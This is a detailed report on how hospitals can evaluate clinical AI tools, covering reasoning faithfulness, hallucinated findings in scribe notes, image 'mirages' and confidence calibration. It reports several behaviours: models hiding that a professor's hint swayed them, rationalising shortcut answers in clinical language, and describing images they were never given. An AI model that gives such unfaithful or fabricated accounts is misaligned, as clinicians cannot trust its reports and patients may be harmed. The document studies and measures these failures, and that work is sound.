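For the professor hint (Young's category is "sycophancy"), the two methods classified 56.5% of the chains the same way. One method found an acknowledgement in 97.3% of the chains and the other in 53.9%, so they would agree on about 53.7% by chance. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is therefore (56.5 − 53.7)/(100 − 53.7), or 0.06.

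In 883 of these disagreements, only the keyword search with judges found an acknowledgement, and in 2 only Claude Sonnet 4 did. In a typical disputed chain, the model mentions that the professor suggested option B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement because the professor appears in the text, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not because the chain presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Young calls the first standard "mention" and the second "dependence", and considers both defensible.

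For a hospital, the disputed chains probably deserve their own category. The model's claim to have reached B independently is doubtful, because it gave a different answer without the hint. But a physician who read that chain would at least know that the input included someone's opinion and could discount the answer accordingly, which is impossible when the explanation never mentions the opinion.

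The scoring method can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models when scored by the keyword search and three judges (98.9%), but seventh when scored by Claude Sonnet 4 (68.3%). The same change moved OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third. When a hospital compares two vendors' published acknowledgement rates, the difference may come from the scoring methods rather than the models.

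Young had no human labels to compare with, so the study does not show which method is most accurate. Zaman and Srivastava did label 100 chains by hand. Their judge model agreed with the labels 80% of the time, mainly because most chains contained no acknowledgement. It found only 31% of the acknowledgements that the human readers had found, and only 36% of those it reported were genuine. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no hint words, and the overall pattern held. The invented hospital has only 45 changed diagnoses, so two physicians could read every explanation instead of using a judge model.

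### Correct answers and the reasons given for them

The removal test can also prove less than its results suggest. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran it on six models with 150 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions that Afolabi and colleagues used. Each model listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time.

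The paper reports that a removal changed the answer 23.3% of the time on average, although its results for the individual models average 25%. Removals changed 21.2% of answers that were originally correct and 39.8% of those that were incorrect. They changed the answer less often on questions where a model answered more consistently (correlation −0.466). Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers on average, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

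Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them in plausible clinical language. If so, a model that keeps giving the same answer may be using the same shortcut each time, and two models that agree may have rationalised the same answer differently. The danger would be that a shortcut that works on exam questions fails in rare or complicated cases. The researchers add that their evidence concerns the models' outputs, not their internal mechanisms.

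Other evidence suggests that correct exam answers can come from shortcuts. Afolabi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, who replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell substantially for every model. A model that had worked out the diagnosis should have chosen the new option because none of the others matched, although questions in this format may simply be harder.

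Bolla and colleagues' figures are not strong evidence for the same conclusion, because two other explanations fit them at least as well.

### Redundant findings

Suppose a model diagnoses PE whenever a patient has at least two of four findings: a swollen leg, a raised D-dimer, a fast pulse and low oxygen. One patient has all four, and the model cites all four. Removing any one of them leaves three, so the diagnosis never changes and the removal test gives a score of 0. Another patient has only the swollen leg and the raised D-dimer. Removing either one changes the diagnosis, so the score is 1. The model applied the same rule to both patients and described it equally well. The scores differ only because the first patient had more evidence than the rule required.

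Exam questions that models answer correctly probably resemble the first patient, since a textbook case tends to include several signs of the same disease. Bolla and colleagues sorted their questions by how many models answered them correctly. For MiniMax-M2.5, removals changed the answer 3.5% of the time on the 102 easy questions and 38.2% of the time on the 23 hard ones. They interpret this as the model using shortcuts more on easy questions. However, redundant findings would produce the same pattern, and they list redundancy among their limitations.

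Removing all the cited findings together, as in the earlier D-dimer example, reduces this problem. A tester can also remove everything in the record except the cited findings. If the answer stays the same, those findings were enough to produce it.

### Answers that change on their own

The removal test also assumes that the answer would have stayed the same without the removal. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often.

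Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 and recorded how often the answers matched. For OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical model, this consistency was 0.73. If that is the average share of runs that gave the most common answer, at least 27% of repeat runs would differ from the original answer even with nothing removed. When the researchers removed a cited concept, the answer changed 28% of the time.

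The table shows the same comparison for all six models. The repeat column gives the minimum implied by each model's consistency. The rewording column comes from a separate experiment in which GPT-4o-mini paraphrased each question three times, with instructions to keep all the clinical details.

| | Unaltered repeat (at least) | Rewording | Removal of a cited concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 16% | 25% |
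| GLM-4.7-Flash | 17% | 30% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 8% | 14% | 33% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 9% | 14% | 13% |
| MedGemma-27B | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 27% | 51% | 28% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, rewording the question changed the answer at least as often as removing a concept the model had cited as a reason. The removal results for these three models are therefore little evidence that the cited concepts mattered. The other three models changed their answers noticeably more often after a removal than after a rewording, so some of the concepts they cited probably mattered.

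These comparisons are rough. Bolla and colleagues do not report the temperature for the removal runs. If it was 0, chance would play a smaller part than the repeat column suggests. A paraphrase also changes the whole question and can lose details. In one printed example, the paraphrase says "distinct facial features" where the original names a small jaw and a cleft palate.

Instability could also explain why incorrect answers change more often than correct ones after a removal. Models tend to make mistakes on questions where their answers vary between runs, so those answers would be likely to change on a second run even if the removal had no effect. The same explanation applies to the link with consistency, since a model that answers more consistently has fewer chance changes counted in its score.

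One of Bolla and colleagues' worked examples shows how hard it is to tell whether a cited concept caused the model's answer. GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts for a newborn with a heart defect, including DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. The researchers count both as causes because removing them changed the answer. But the case as printed mentions neither, so it is unclear what they removed. DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis, and hypoparathyroidism restates the answer it chose, "Low PTH". If the researchers removed nothing, the model gave two different answers to the same question.

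Studies that measure faithfulness in other ways do not find the same pattern. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, used arithmetic tasks, for which a program can calculate the new correct answer after an edit. They counted a changed answer only if it matched the new correct one, which a random change would seldom do. In their main run, the rate of such changes was 7.4 percentage points higher among tasks the model had originally answered correctly than among all tasks. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) reports that answers were less faithful when the model was more uncertain, and finds no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness. In contrast, the least consistent answers looked the most faithful by Bolla and colleagues' measure. These results do not rule out their conclusion for medical questions, but they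 make the removal score a doubtful basis for it.

### A repeat run as a control

A hospital can separate the effect of removing information from chance variation by running each version of a case several times. For the invented patient, a tester could run the original record, the record without the D-dimer, and the record without an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's occupation, ten times each. The last version is a placebo that shows how often the answer changes merely because the text is different. Pan and Pan build similar placebo edits into their tasks.

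If the model diagnoses pulmonary embolism in 9 of 10 runs with the original record, 8 of 10 with the occupation removed and 3 of 10 with the D-dimer removed, the D-dimer probably mattered. If the counts are 7, 6 and 6, there is no sign that it did. Either way, a single run of each version could easily have misled the tester. Ten runs are too few to detect a small effect in one patient, so the tester would need to combine results from many cases.

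Afolabi and colleagues' removal experiment had no such control. They used the vendors' default settings and compared the answer to each altered question with a single answer to the original. They also describe the procedure as removing reasoning steps, but they redacted passages of the question, and the model then wrote new reasoning for the altered case. Their experiment can show whether a finding in the question affects the answer, but they did not test whether the written reasoning affects it.

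The conclusion that removals helped more often than they harmed comes from causal net flip, which is the damage rate minus the rescue rate. A negative value means that wrong answers became right at a higher rate than right answers became wrong.

| | Causal net flip | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | −0.28 | −0.54 to −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.16 | −0.40 to 0.07 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.09 |

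Only ChatGPT's interval excludes zero, and instability in a model's answers could also produce a negative value. A model that wavers between two options and happens to choose the wrong one has a good chance of choosing the right one next time, while an answer that is right in nearly every run will rarely change. Some wrong answers would therefore be corrected on a second attempt even if nothing were redacted.

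### What accuracy, consistency and agreement can stand in for

A hospital can use accuracy to estimate how often a tool will be right about patients like those in the test. That may be enough for a narrow task, such as flagging scans for earlier review, if the patients and records stay much the same. Accuracy cannot replace a test of the tool's reasons when a clinician uses them to decide whether to overrule it. High accuracy is not a warning sign about the reasons either, because Bolla and colleagues' results do not show that correct answers come with worse reasons than incorrect ones once redundancy and instability are taken into account.

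A clinician can infer from consistency that another run would probably have given the same answer. Consistency also makes a removal test much easier to interpret. But a model that copies "?PE" from every referral note is perfectly consistent too. A hospital has to measure separately how well consistency predicts a correct answer, which is a question about confidence.

Agreement between models is weaker support than it appears. MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer to 94% of the 150 questions, or 141. MiniMax was correct on 128, so if these counts come from the same runs, the two models can have been right together on at most 128. On at least 13 questions they must have agreed on the same wrong answer. MedGemma made only 17 errors in all, so MiniMax shared most of them and would rarely have exposed one. (Some of the shared errors might be mistakes in the answer key.)

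The low overlap between the models' cited concepts is weak evidence that they reasoned differently. Bolla and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of concepts that appeared on both lists by the number that appeared on at least one, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or 11%. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists overlapped by about 7% on average, slightly less than the 8.8% between different models. Differences in wording may account for much of the low overlap, since "leg swelling" and "unilateral oedema" could count as different concepts.

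Two models that read the same referral note can agree because both copied the guess in it. Their agreement would be more informative if the hospital removed "?PE" (suspected pulmonary embolism) from one model's copy.

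## Whether the cited findings are in the record or the image

In the invented case, a hospital can look in the patient's record for the leg swelling and raised D-dimer that the model cited. A statement has support if the record, the recording of the consultation or the image confirms it. Checking for support requires only the output and its source, so a hospital can do it with any vendor's product without rerunning the model.

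A cited finding may be in the record or image but have played no part in the model's answer. For example, the model might cite a swollen left leg, which the patient does have, but have based its diagnosis on the "?PE" in the referral note. That explanation is supported by the record but unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

A supported finding may also be false. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples and filed another patient's raised D-dimer under this patient's name, the model's statement would match the record and be wrong about the patient. The reverse can happen too, since the leg may be swollen although nobody wrote it down. (How the model could have known is another matter.)

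### The claim-by-claim check

One sentence can contain a correct finding and an invented one, so the check works on single statements.

1. Split the output into statements that each make one claim. "Left leg swollen and D-dimer raised" becomes two statements.
2. For each statement, retrieve the passages of the record or transcript most likely to bear on it.
3. Compare the statement with those passages and label it supported, contradicted or not found.
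4. Have a physician list the important facts in the record without looking at the output, then mark which of them the output includes.

The checker can label only what the output states, so the physician's list is needed to catch omitted facts. Claims about what the software did, such as "I consulted the guideline", need to be checked against system logs instead.

The results give two ratios:

support share = supported statements / all statements

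inclusion share = important facts included / important facts in the record

Suppose the software drafts this note for the invented patient: "64-year-old, short of breath. Left leg swollen. D-dimer raised. No previous clots."

| Statement | What the record contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 64 | Age 64 | Supported |
| The patient is short of breath | Shortness of breath, in the nurse's observations | Supported |
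| The left leg is swollen | "Both legs look normal" | Contradicted |
| The D-dimer is raised | A result above the normal range | Supported |
| The patient has had no previous clots | Nothing about earlier clots | Not found |

The support share is 3/5, or 60%. The physician lists four important facts: the shortness of breath, the raised D-dimer, a low oxygen level and a knee replacement three weeks ago. The note includes two of them, so the inclusion share is 50%. Omitting the knee replacement matters a great deal, because surgery makes a clot more likely and could also explain the raised D-dimer.

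If the vendor deleted the two faulty statements, the support share would rise to 100% and the inclusion share would stay at 50%. A vendor that reports only the support share can therefore improve it by making the notes shorter. Both shares give every item the same weight, so a hospital needs to record separately how much harm each error could cause.

### Using a model as the checker

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automated the first three steps for the part of a discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. It splits both the summary and the patient's earlier notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes, and a judge model compares them. One AI-written summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's breathing tube. The nursing notes recorded that the tube was for a procedure, so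 the judge model rejected the statement.

To test the system, the researchers collected 13,290 statements from summaries for 100 patients, some written by a model and some by the patients' own clinicians. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label. The time required explains the interest in automation.

On the AI-written summaries, the system matched the clinicians' consensus for 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Two clinicians agreed with each other on 84.7% and 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system exceeds the average clinician at this task, but they are comparing agreement with a consensus to agreement between two individuals, either of whom may be wrong. If every disagreement was two against one, a typical clinician matched the majority on about 92% of sentences and 94% of claims.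 By that estimate, the system was level with clinicians on sentences and somewhat worse on claims. (The estimate favours the clinicians a little, because each one's own vote counts towards the majority.)

The averages also obscure the difficult cases. Where at least one clinician had labelled an AI-written claim "not supported", agreement among the clinicians was only 34%. The system was poor at separating statements that conflict with the record from statements the record doesn't mention. This distinction matters to clinicians because if the nurse's note contradicts a claim of leg swelling, the claim probably has to be removed, but if nobody recorded the swelling, the clinician has a reason to examine the leg.

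Chung and colleagues' system treats the record as true. If a physician once entered "previous deep vein thrombosis" by mistake and others copied it into five later notes, the system will find six supporting passages that all come from one error. Chung and colleagues point out that errors can remain in earlier notes even after someone has corrected them in a newer one.

A record can also be incomplete. The clinicians who wrote their own summaries had talked to the patients and seen documents missing from the dataset, so the dataset did not support many of their statements. A statement labeled "not found" therefore needs checking, but the label alone does not show that the model invented it.

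Judge models also miss errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports that a single run of its checker missed half of the detectable hallucinations (statements with no basis in the source), and recommends three runs where missing an error would have serious consequences. When the judges disagreed about a claim but the checker accepted it, the claim was wrong more than twelve times as often as a randomly chosen one, so a hospital with little staff time could have a physician review those claims first.

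A rate from a judge model alone is only a screening figure. In *CuraView* (2026), a detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) in discharge summaries from Meditron-7B, an older medical model, but no physician reviewed the flags. A hospital can correct such a rate if it has measured how often the judge errs.

### Inventions in scribes' notes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Some of their clearest made-up findings come from telephone consultations, where nobody can examine the patient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found that two of three commercial scribes had written examination findings for such calls. During one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still contained a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

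The researchers ran the same 142 consultations through all three products and obtained 565 notes. The consultations included recordings with actors as patients and scenarios the researchers wrote. A language model searched each note for errors in 12 passes. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each important candidate error, and a third model settled disagreements. 618 errors remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who later read that note might withhold aspirin from the patient during a heart attack.

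The scribes had no access to a patient record, which may have inflated the rate. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a record might have prevented, lowers the rate to 24.8%.

The instruction to the checking models had a much larger effect. The strict instruction was to reject a candidate error if there was any defensible reason to. When the researchers used a lenient instruction on a fifth of the notes, with the same model and evidence, the model confirmed 79.0% of the candidate errors, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes were judged to contain an error.

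It isn't clear which standard is better. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged every rejected candidate in their samples (nine in one, four in the other) to be a real error. Either the strict standard discards many real errors or, as Fox and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians tend to accept whatever someone has flagged.

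Part of the disagreement is about inference. If a patient describes burning pain after meals and the scribe writes "symptoms suggest reflux", a strict checker would flag the phrase, while many doctors would accept it. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that such medical inference is different from fabrication. Fox and colleagues cite work by Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's research team, in which treating reasonable inferences as supported changed the share of flagged content nearly fourfold. A hospital comparing two scribes should test both with the same checker and instructions, because the vendors' own error rates may be based on different standards.

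Error rates also depend on whether sentences or whole notes are counted. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues, in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If errors were spread independently, a note of 20 such sentences would have a 26% chance of containing at least one, which is not far from one note in three. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of these errors could affect a patient's diagnosis or management.

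Physicians who review their own patients' notes report fewer hallucinations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis rated 356 drafts from an AI scribe in 2024. They found hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts, and in 5.3% they found an error of some kind that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. They relied on memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so they may have missed plausible details that nobody had mentioned.

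Fabrication also occurs in many products. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined tests of 20 scribes that the province went on to approve. Each scribe processed the same two simulated recordings. Nine fabricated information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. The responsible minister replied that these errors arose in testing and not in live use, according to Futurism's *Doctors' AI Systems Are Hallucinating Nonexistent Medical Issues During Appointments With Patients*. Two recordings are too few to estimate any product's error rate.

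Physicians' notes also contain errors. In a vendor's comparison by Palm and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI-written notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. A hospital should run its check on some of its own staff's notes before interpreting an AI scribe's error rate.

### Omissions

In most audits with human reviewers, scribes left out facts more often than they invented them. Fox and colleagues list four such audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors. Their own figure was 23%, perhaps because their strict standard excluded many omissions. The results are closer when counted by note. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues found them in 18%.

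Overall quality ratings can hide omissions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* rated the notes from six primary-care AI scribes as good or excellent, although all six omitted something. In Ontario, 17 of the 20 approved scribes missed key details about a patient's mental health in at least one of two tests.

Clinicians' edits to an AI scribe's drafts can reveal omissions with little extra work. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026) compared a scribe's drafts with the final notes for 248 patients in Melbourne. Clinicians made 872 additions, and in 722 of them (83%) the added content was already in the transcript. The scribe had therefore left out information it had received, although some additions may reflect a doctor's preference for more detail. At least one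 author is affiliated with the company that supplied the scribe. This method finds only the omissions that a clinician noticed and corrected.

Other facts never reach the transcript. A physician may see a swollen leg and say nothing about it, so a scribe that works from audio cannot record it, and a checker that compares the note with the transcript will not detect the omission. Video might help. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that a scribe with video left out only 10 of 2,160 details in simulated medication histories.

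A chain of thought can also omit much of the record. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, measured what share of the medical concepts in a clinical text appeared in the model's reasoning. Answers were more accurate when that share was higher. This doesn't prove that fuller reasoning causes better answers, since a long and messy record could lower both the share and the accuracy.

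### Cited guidelines and papers

Some tools support their advice with references, and a hospital can check these in the same way, using the cited source in place of the patient's record. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced SourceCheckup, which splits a model's answer into medical statements, downloads the pages the model cited, and tests whether they support the statements. According to the summary of this work in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models that retrieve sources before they answer.

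A source can support a statement and still be unsuitable for the patient. A guideline might give a D-dimer threshold for ruling out a clot in people who walk into a clinic, but that threshold would be of little use three weeks after a knee replacement. Even a good checking system can miss small errors of this kind. In the work on cardiology guidelines, the errors that remained were mostly slightly wrong numerical thresholds or recommendation strengths, and the paper suggests that the model was recalling an older guideline or one for a similar group of patients.

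### Findings in images

A checker can't verify a finding cited from an X-ray by looking up a sentence, as they could with a written record. For older image classifiers, developers often offered a heat map as evidence that the model had used the right part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained parameters of image models with random ones and found that some heat-map methods still produced nearly the same picture, so those maps could not have been showing what the model had learned. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared heat maps for chest X-rays with regions that radiologists had outlined, and the maps located the findings less accurately than a radiologist did.

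Newer tests change the image or the accompanying text to see how the explanation is affected. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (Moll, Graf and colleagues, 2026) did this with chest X-ray questions and six models that accept both images and text. The explanations were scored for clinical fidelity, which is close to support, and for causal attribution, which is close to faithfulness. Proprietary models scored 25.0% on attribution and open-source models 1.4%, even though some open-source models answered just as accurately. The gap in fidelity was smaller, at 36.1% against 31.7%.

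Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and a model that acknowledged a planted cue did not necessarily base its explanation on the X-ray. These results rely on scores from an automated evaluator. Its rankings agreed fairly well with radiologists' rankings on attribution (0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) but less well on fidelity (0.39), so the fidelity scores are rough. The radiologists disagreed with one another about as much.

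A more drastic test withholds the image, so any finding the model describes is unsupported. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images in 20 categories without supplying any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since succeeded), confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind common in evaluations, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage.

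In a hospital, this could happen when an upload fails. If the invented patient's chest X-ray never reached the model, the physician might still receive a fluent description of it, and that description might report disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal results, and its frequent answers included heart attacks and melanoma.

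Models can also score well on image tests without images. Asadi and colleagues calculated a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without the images / accuracy with the images.

Across four models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images, with medical benchmarks at the higher end. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it outperformed the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

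The mirage score does not show that models ignore the images they receive. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly with images and 60% without, for a mirage score of 75%. Random guessing alone would get 25% right, for a score of 31%. Clues in the wording could account for the rest, even if the model uses the image whenever it has one.

A hospital can compare a model's answers with and without the image on its own cases. *Mirage Probes* (2026) uses this comparison as indirect evidence, because the output alone cannot show whether the model used the image. A tester could ask a chest X-ray tool the same question with the patient's X-ray, with no image, with a blank image and with another patient's X-ray. If the tool reports a shadow at the base of the right lung every time, its description probably does not come from the image.

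Another patient's X-ray may be the hardest of these conditions. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a method for training models to refuse when the image is blank or does not belong to the question. Training reduced the rate of mirages in such cases from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The trained models produced no mirages on blank images, and their remaining failures came from real images of the right kind that belonged to a different question. They also refused some valid images, so a hospital testing such a tool should count wrongful refusals as well as mirages.

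## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

In the invented case, the model's stated confidence in pulmonary embolism (PE) was 90%. One patient's result cannot show whether that was too high, because even a tool that is right nine times in ten will sometimes be wrong. To check, a hospital has to collect many answers given with 90% confidence and count how many were correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

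A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at each confidence level. Suppose a hospital follows up 300 diagnoses. The tool stated 90% confidence in 200 of them, and 150 of those (75%) were right. It stated 70% confidence in the other 100, and 65 of those (65%) were right. The tool was overconfident by 15 percentage points at the higher level and by 5 at the lower. The larger gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since a tool that was truly 90% accurate would seldom score below 85% on 200 answers.

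The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the *n* answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. A bin with *n*ₘ answers has a weight of *n*ₘ/*n*:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

In the example, ECE = (200/300) × 0.15 + (100/300) × 0.05, or about 0.117. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so a tool that was underconfident by the same amounts would get the same score.

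The Brier score compares each answer's confidence, *p*ᵢ, with its outcome, *y*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A right answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The 300 answers have a Brier score of 0.217. A perfect score is 0, and a tool that always stated 50% would score 0.25.

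Whether a physician could use the confidence to pick out wrong answers depends on discrimination, which is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Neither number measures this directly. On the measure described earlier, where guessing scores 0.5, the example tool scores 0.55 when ties count as half. The hospital could correct the calibration by displaying 75% whenever the tool states 90%, and 65% whenever it states 70%. The calibration error on these cases would fall to zero, but discrimination would stay at 0.55 because the ranking would not change.

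The opposite combination also occurs. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on the histories and photographs of 200 patients, each with one of four blistering diseases of the mouth. Both models have successors, but they are among the most recent with published medical calibration results.

| Stated confidence | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini Pro 3 |
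|---|---|---|
| Low (0–49%) | 4 of 18 right | No answers |
| Moderate (50–79%) | 92 of 94 right | 52 of 72 right |
| High (80–100%) | 88 of 88 right | 120 of 128 right |

Claude had a worse calibration error than Gemini (0.251 against 0.083), based on the probabilities each model assigned to the four diseases. Claude's confidence was too low, since 98% of its moderate-confidence answers were correct. But 14 of its 16 errors had low confidence, and the counts in the table give a discrimination (how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones) of about 0.96 for Claude and 0.71 for Gemini. Most of Claude's errors were the same confusion between two diseases, so its confidence might not separate correct answers from wrong ones as well on a more varied set of patients.

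### Honest reports of uncertainty

A model can report its own uncertainty accurately and still be badly calibrated. If it diagnoses PE in nine of ten repeat runs and states 90% confidence, the figure accurately reflects how consistent its answers are. But if it is copying "?PE" from the referral notes, and only 60% of those guesses are right, 90% is far too high. Conversely, a tool that states 80% for every patient and is right for 80% of them is calibrated overall, even if its repeat runs agree completely for some patients and split evenly for others.

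Researchers call this honesty "faithful calibration", although it concerns confidence rather than reasons. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives the usual score for a response with *L* statements:

honesty score = 1 − (1/*L*) × Σ |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

A judge model estimates the expressed confidence from a statement's wording. Researchers typically estimate internal confidence as the share of repeated runs that do not contradict the statement. They score how closely the two match and give each level of internal confidence equal weight in the average, so a model whose runs nearly always agree cannot score well just by using confident wording. On this scale, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust;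 Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026).

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested seven models and found that training a model to reason before it answers does not by itself raise the score. It also estimated internal confidence in three ways and got different results from the same reasoning text. A model may therefore have no single internal level of confidence for its words to match.

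Developers can directly train models to be honest about their uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes models on answers whose hedging matches how consistently the model gives the same answer across repeated runs. A model trained this way would still sound certain about a mistake if it made the same mistake in every run.

### Ways to obtain a confidence figure

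| Method | Does it work through a vendor's interface? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Yes | A few tokens, or one short request |
| Interpreting hedging words | Yes | A conversion table or a judge model |
| Token probabilities | Only if the vendor exposes them | Almost none |
| Sampling agreement | Yes | Often 10 to 20 full runs |
| Semantic entropy | Yes, in a version that counts answers | Repeated runs, plus a model to compare meanings |

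Researchers ask models for their confidence in different ways. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, sent each model its own answer in a second request and asked for a score from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain). Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, had models divide 100% among four answer options. These requests may not produce the same figure, so a calibration result applies only to the wording used. Some models hardly vary their scores. *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study of children's wrist X-rays, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of images.

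Hedging words have to be converted into numbers before they can be compared with accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) has models choose from a list of terms and converts each term to a number using a fixed table. A physician may take "probable" to mean a different number from the one in the table.

If a hospital can get a model's token probabilities, using them takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities, but in Kumaran's experiments token probabilities were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both findings can be true, because a measure can separate right answers from wrong ones well without matching how often the answers are right.

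Sampling agreement needs only the answers. If a model diagnoses PE in 12 of 20 runs and pneumonia in the other 8, its agreement on PE is 60%. Free text makes the counting harder, because "PE", "pulmonary embolism" and "a clot in the lung" are the same diagnosis. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) built on it to detect hallucinations. A second model groups the answers by meaning, and the evaluator calculates how widely they are spread over the groups:

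semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ⱼ log₂ *p*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*. Suppose ten runs give "pulmonary embolism" four times, "PE" three times, "a clot in the lung" twice and "pneumonia" once. Counted as four different answers, they have an entropy of 1.85 bits, which looks like serious doubt. Grouped by meaning, they split nine to one, and the entropy is only 0.47 bits.

In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on 94 multiple-choice cases, with 20 runs per case. They also tried a combined score, which multiplies an answer's share of the runs by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of the 20 runs diagnosed PE, with an average stated confidence of 80%, PE would score 0.60 × 80%, or 48%. Each cell of the table gives discrimination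 first (higher is better), then calibration error (lower is better).

| | First stated confidence | Sampling agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 / 0.208 | 0.79 / 0.168 | 0.83 / 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 / 0.176 | 0.74 / 0.206 | 0.77 / 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 / 0.340 | 0.67 / 0.304 | 0.68 / 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 / 0.468 | 0.58 / 0.413 | 0.63 / 0.356 |

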